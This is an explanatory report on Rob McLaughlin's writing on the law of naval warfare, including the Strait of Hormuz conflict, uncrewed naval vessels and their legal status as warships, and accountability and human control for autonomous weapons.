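Either side could sink the other's warships without warning. A navy should normally stop and search a merchant ship first, then capture it if there are grounds. If the navy cannot bring a captured ship into port, it may sometimes sink the ship once the crew is safe, although states disagree about doing this to neutral ships. A navy may attack a neutral merchant ship only if the ship becomes a military objective, for instance by forcibly resisting a search or supplying enemy forces. A neutral tanker taking Gulf oil to ordinary customers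 does neither of these things.

The United States defines military objectives more broadly, to include exports that pay for an enemy's war. The authors rejected this definition because the law already provides other ways to attack an enemy's trade, such as capture and blockade. The American definition could also be used against American interests, since Iran was fighting several Gulf states that depend on oil exports.

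The authors said Iran could not lawfully close the strait to neutral ships, which keep their right of passage in wartime, or use mines to the same effect. The strait runs through Iranian and Omani waters. Oman said it was neutral, but the authors thought Iran's strikes on Omani territory might have made Oman a party to the war. If so, the two sides could lawfully fight on the Omani side of the strait as well.

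They also warned about President Trump's request that other countries help escort merchant ships. If neutral warships joined an American convoy, Iran could attack them and the ships they were escorting, and the warships' governments would become parties to the war. A convoy of only neutral ships and neutral escorts would keep its protection.

Chatham House's *The Strait of Hormuz, shipping, and law* (2026) agrees on most of this, including the risk to American convoys. It states the main rule more simply, as a ban on direct attacks on merchant ships, and adds that Iran could seize US and Israeli merchant ships, as well as neutral ships carrying contraband.

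On 13 April the United States declared a blockade of Iranian ports. A later Just Security article found this blockade closer to the traditional rules than the earlier operations, and referred readers to Schmitt and McLaughlin for the conditions for a blockade. In August the Strait of Hormuz was still closed, and Iran demanded an end to the blockade before it would let ships through, according to Just Security's *Iran’s Conditions for Reopening Hormuz* (2026).

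## How he came to write on new military technologies

McLaughlin was writing about new military technology by 2011, when he asked in *Unmanned Naval Vehicles at Sea* whether existing law was adequate for uncrewed surface and underwater vessels. Some of these vessels are remotely controlled and others steer themselves.

The article appeared in the *Journal of Law, Information and Science*, an Australian journal. It had already published a long survey of the law on uncrewed vehicles in 2008 and, in 2010, an article on nanotechnology weapons co-written by Hitoshi Nasu, who later edited a book with McLaughlin. An article by the American lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell on a decade of drone strikes seems to start on the page after McLaughlin's ends. The editors may have been collecting articles on drones and asked him for one, but that is a guess.

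In September 2012, scholars and practitioners met at ANU for a workshop on new technologies and the law of armed conflict. Nasu and McLaughlin, who both had posts there, then edited a 2014 book on the subject, covering cyber operations, space, nanotechnology and uncrewed systems. In their introduction, *Conundrum of New Technologies in the Law of Armed Conflict*, they started from the premise that lawyers cannot judge how a technology will change war without looking closely at how the technology works.

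In the closing chapter, *Challenges of New Technologies for the Law of Armed Conflict*, Nasu and McLaughlin reported that most people at the workshop thought the existing law was flexible enough to cover new technologies. Many contributors agreed, though they noted where the law needed clarifying.

These publications show when he took up the subject but not why. His years at sea are a likely reason, and that experience shows in his chapter of the book, which discusses radar, fog and the geometry of collisions.

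### General principles first

In that chapter, McLaughlin argued that the general principles of the law of armed conflict and the law of the sea were enough to govern uncrewed vessels for the time being. He didn't think the law was complete, but he thought states should write detailed rules only after they had used the technology and found out which problems were really new.

One of his examples was the CIA's drone strikes on the Taliban in Pakistan. A lawyer assessing a strike has to ask whether the rules of war or of policing apply, whether the person firing is a combatant, whether the strike violated Pakistan's territory, and whether the attacker identified the target properly. The lawyer would have to ask the same questions if a special forces sniper had fired from a nearby hill.

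He reasoned the same way about collisions. International rules require every vessel to keep a proper lookout. In thick fog, an officer on the bridge may navigate almost entirely by radar, and McLaughlin saw little difference between that and a controller ashore reading the same radar picture. He also expected most uncrewed surface craft to be fast. A vessel much faster than the traffic around it can collide only with something in a narrow arc ahead, so its lookout is easier to keep. He acknowledged that this advantage would shrink as other vessels got faster too.

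McLaughlin thought uncrewed craft might make some confrontations less dangerous. Submarines must travel on the surface in another state's territorial sea, but states sometimes disagree about where that sea begins. He cited the 1992 collision between USS Baton Rouge and a Russian submarine as an example. If a coastal state sank a crewed submarine in such a dispute, the deaths could lead to war. Losing an uncrewed one would cost money but kill nobody. He admitted that states might also use force more often against craft with nobody aboard, but thought the lower stakes would outweigh this. He had no real incidents to test that judgement against.

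McLaughlin used the 1899 ban on expanding bullets as a warning against writing rules too early. The ban was a response to the British dum-dum bullet, and it prohibits a type of bullet rather than an effect. Many police forces now prefer a related type because it tends to stay in the body, while a standard military bullet can pass through and hit a bystander. Armies still may not use such bullets against an enemy, even where they would protect civilians. He feared that a ban on armed uncrewed vehicles, based on the number of civilians they killed at the time, could likewise outlast the problem. A drone that can watch a target for many hours can wait until fewer civilians are nearby.

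The example supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. The 1899 ban has gone out of date because it is tied to a technical description. A rule about results, or about which decisions people must make, would be less likely to do so. States have also written some rules early without obvious harm. McLaughlin himself mentioned the 1977 treaty against altering the environment as a weapon, and in 1995 states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons.

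### Responsibility for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is harder to fit into existing law than a remotely controlled one because no person fires it. The US Department of Defense defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) gives this definition and warns that the law lags behind the technology on who is responsible when such a weapon kills the wrong person.

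McLaughlin argued in 2014 that responsibility could usually be traced. He imagined an autonomous vessel that fires missiles at a refugees' truck ashore after mistaking it for a military vehicle. Lawyers could look for responsibility at several points, starting long before the attack.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Reviewers would need test results showing whether the vessel could distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and whether its expected use would cause excessive civilian harm. If the vessel later behaved differently in service, the state would have to review it again.

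The commander who sends out the vessel still has the usual duty to check the target, and must also choose the available weapon that best avoids harming civilians. A commander with both a crewed and an autonomous system would therefore have to compare their records in similar conditions. If the autonomous system had made more mistakes, that would weigh heavily against using it. The commander could not escape this duty by saying that the machine chose the target.

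The law of command responsibility requires commanders to find out what happened when an attack goes wrong and to change how they use the weapon. McLaughlin thought it inconceivable that a military would fail to investigate the first casualties caused by a fully autonomous vehicle. Later commanders would then know about the fault and could be criminally liable if they ignored it.

One objection is that there may be nobody to convict. A designer, a maintenance team, an analyst who set the search parameters and a commander might each make a small or reasonable mistake, and together these mistakes could kill dozens of people. McLaughlin called this an extremely serious concern and accepted that sometimes nobody would be punished. He replied that such cases already arise in law, because soldiers and commanders make honest mistakes, equipment fails, and a tragic result is not always a crime. If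 people had deliberately blurred responsibility to avoid punishment, prosecutors could still use existing offences such as conspiracy and aiding and abetting.

This shows that the gap in criminal liability is not new, but the gap may still grow. If many people each contribute a little to what an autonomous weapon does, disasters for which no one is to blame may become more common. McLaughlin's point about the duty to inquire also does less for the first victims, because it helps mainly after the first accident, when the fault is known. But he did not think criminal liability was the only kind that mattered. He wanted a traceable line of control and responsibility for using the weapon, and accepted that general principles might no longer be enough where that line disappeared.

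### Whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship

A navy also needs to know how the law classifies an uncrewed vessel. Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries outward marks identifying it as a warship of that state. It must be under the command of a commissioned officer whose name is on the service list, and "manned by a crew" under military discipline.

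In 2014 McLaughlin went through the legal requirements for a warship. A navy can easily own and mark an uncrewed vessel, and an officer might command it from a distance. He found it much harder to say that a vessel with nobody aboard is manned, unless lawyers treat the control room ashore as part of the ship. He therefore concluded that a craft controlled from shore is not strictly a warship, whether partly or fully autonomous.

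McLaughlin treated an uncrewed craft that a warship launches and controls as an extension of that ship, like its helicopter. A warship passing through an archipelago's sea lanes has to keep moving, but its helicopter can fly ahead to identify another vessel and then return. Legally, the helicopter counts as one of the ship's sensors, and he thought the same could apply to its uncrewed craft. Under the German navy's handbook, drones controlled by a warship likewise share its status and immunity.

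He saw no need to stretch the definition of a warship to cover craft controlled from shore. UNCLOS gives both warships and government ships on non-commercial service sovereign immunity, which protects them from boarding, arrest or seizure by other states. It does not require a government ship of this kind to have a crew, so an uncrewed naval vessel could have the same immunity without being a warship.

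Immunity does not include belligerent rights, which are the rights to attack, blockade, visit and capture at sea during an armed conflict. The US Navy's 2022 handbook reserves these for warships, as the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* explains. If McLaughlin's reading of Article 29 is right, an uncrewed patrol vessel controlled from shore would be immune from arrest by other states but could not lawfully stop a blockade-runner.

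Whether a craft counts as a warship also matters in peacetime. In The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* (2023), the Australian law professor Natalie Klein pointed out that a coastal state has fewer options against a foreign warship in its waters than against other ships. It can tell the warship to leave, but it can take "necessary steps" against any other ship that breaks the rules of innocent passage. Klein thought it at least arguable that a remotely controlled craft could meet the definition of a warship, but saw more difficulty with a fully autonomous one.

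McLaughlin returned to the question with Klein, Douglas Guilfoyle and Md Saiful Karim in *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They traced the definition of a warship to a 1907 Hague convention and said it was aimed at privateering. Privateers were private shipowners whom governments licensed to capture enemy ships, a practice that European powers had agreed to abolish in 1856. By this account, the definition was meant to restrict the powers of war to disciplined state forces. That weakens the literal reading of "manned" that McLaughlin had favoured in 2014, because a naval crew at a control desk is under the same discipline as a crew at sea.

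The 2020 article also raises a problem for his argument about immunity, because a small underwater drone cannot be a government ship unless it is a ship. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone, and Kraska and another American lawyer, Raul Pedrozo, argued that the seizure broke the law of the sea. McLaughlin and his co-authors were not persuaded by the arguments that the drone was a ship. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 guide edited by Yoram Dinstein and Arne Willy Dahl, avoids this problem by giving immunity to all uncrewed maritime systems that a state uses only for non-commercial government service. It treats their wartime status as a separate question.

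Other specialists had doubted that these craft could be warships. Schmitt and Goddard (2016), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, thought it unclear whether they were ships, and unlikely that they could be warships even if they were. When experts met online to update the San Remo Manual, many opposed treating certain uncrewed systems as warships. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German law professor, described the dispute in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). Some members of the group, unhappy with its slow pace and the limits on changing the old rules, left to write a separate guide.

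That guide takes the opposite view from McLaughlin's 2014 chapter, although he is one of its nine authors. The first edition of *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023), by Kraska, Pedrozo and colleagues, recognised every state's right to designate an uncrewed maritime system as a warship. Heintschel von Heinegg, another author, defended this with the argument from privateering and said that the definition concerned military discipline. McLaughlin may have changed his mind, and the 2020 article suggests how. But the manual did not require unanimous agreement on formal rules, so his name on it does not prove that he accepted this passage.

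McLaughlin seems to have had no leading part in the 2025 second edition of the Newport Manual. Four of the original authors edited it, and the introduction to *David Letts on the "Updated Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare"* (2025) names David Letts, Heintschel von Heinegg, Pedrozo and Kraska as the people mainly behind it. The editors added that even a vessel operating independently of human decisions may have a commanding officer and a crew who are ashore or on another ship.

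They also put the explosive boats that Russia and Ukraine steer into targets in a separate category. According to Kraska's summary for the Lieber Institute, these boats are weapons, not warships. This makes sense because an expendable boat is used much like a torpedo, which does not need an officer or a crew. The dispute over Article 29 matters more for large uncrewed vessels that are meant to return, especially if navies want them to stop and search other ships.

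### Meaningful human control and the limits of analogy

In *Five Potential Drivers of the Relationship between LOAC and Technology*, a 2019 post for the website Opinio Juris, McLaughlin considered what influences, other than the technology itself, might change the relationship between technology and the law of armed conflict over the following twenty years. He presented them as possibilities, not predictions.

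He argued that rivalry between states made them reluctant to negotiate new treaties, and he described the UN talks on autonomous weapons as one of the resulting dead ends. As long as that reluctance lasted, states would have to make do with existing law, which he thought was the best course in the circumstances.

A shocking event could change this. After Israel used cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006, campaigners and sympathetic governments pushed through a treaty banning them within two years. States might also unsettle the law, as China and Russia had begun to do by questioning whether the law of armed conflict applied to cyber operations. Or experts might write an unofficial guide that some governments disliked enough to make their own rules in response. McLaughlin later co-wrote an unofficial expert guide, the Newport Manual.

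McLaughlin's remaining factor was the limit of reasoning by analogy. Lawyers usually deal with a new technology by comparing it with an old one. For example, they treat a cyber attack like a physical attack if its effects are similar. McLaughlin thought a technology might one day be too different for such comparisons to work. He thought the most likely cause by about 2039 was a major advance in artificial intelligence with clear military uses, although he stressed that this might not happen.

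He did not think autonomous weapons had reached that point. He wrote that it was "detrimental to progress" in understanding how the law deals with autonomy to focus on "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep real control over weapons that can choose their own targets. He did not explain why in the post, but his 2014 chapter suggests a reason: people already exercise control when they design, test, review and deploy a weapon, and people who debate the moment of attack can miss this.

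Supporters of meaningful human control think that these earlier decisions are not enough. The law requires an attacker to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and the answer can change in minutes if a bus arrives or a passenger ship comes into view. They argue that somebody must understand how the weapon will behave, limit where and for how long it operates, and be able to stop it. Otherwise, nobody has made the required judgement about that particular attack. Many supporters also object on moral grounds. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that robots should not have the power of life and death over people. McLaughlin and Nasu cited the report in their introduction.

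McLaughlin and the supporters of human control agree on more than his criticism suggests. Both expect a commander to know the weapon's limits and decide whether it suits the task. They differ over a weapon that has passed its review and has a good record but attacks without human supervision. McLaughlin's approach could allow its use if the commander's decision to send it was reasonable, while many supporters of human control would find it unacceptable however good its record was.

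Official UN conclusions have been closer to McLaughlin's position. In August 2019 the UN's group of government experts on autonomous weapons agreed that any use of them must comply with existing international law, including the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and taking precautions in attack. The agreement settled very little, because both supporters and opponents of a new treaty can accept it.

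The sea may be an easier place than land to use autonomous weapons lawfully. In his 2025 article on naval warfare, McLaughlin warned against borrowing rules from land warfare. An attacker at sea mainly has to identify a vessel, not a person, so machines have been able to do a simple version of the task for decades. The 2020 article mentions the CAPTOR, a retired American mine that was moored to the seabed, listened for passing vessels and released a torpedo only at submarines. The CAPTOR could not have judged whether an attack would harm too many civilians, but it was much less likely to encounter them under the sea than a similar weapon would be in a city.

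McLaughlin's more recent work on uncrewed vessels is mostly about practical uses. *Maritime autonomous vehicles and drug trafficking by sea*, which he wrote with Klein, covers how states use these vessels to watch for smugglers and how smugglers use them to carry drugs. He edited *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles and International Law* (2025) with the same three co-authors as in 2020, and wrote its chapter on long-range underwater craft that gather intelligence.

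McLaughlin also joined Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard in urging designers to make early uncrewed vessels able to rescue people from the water, and to tell the public that they had done so, according to Defense.info's *The Coming of Unmanned Vessels to Maritime Warfare*. A crewed warship can pick up survivors after a battle, but an uncrewed vessel may have no way to get them aboard and nowhere to put them. The three suggested that designers imagine being at sea in wartime and needing rescue themselves.
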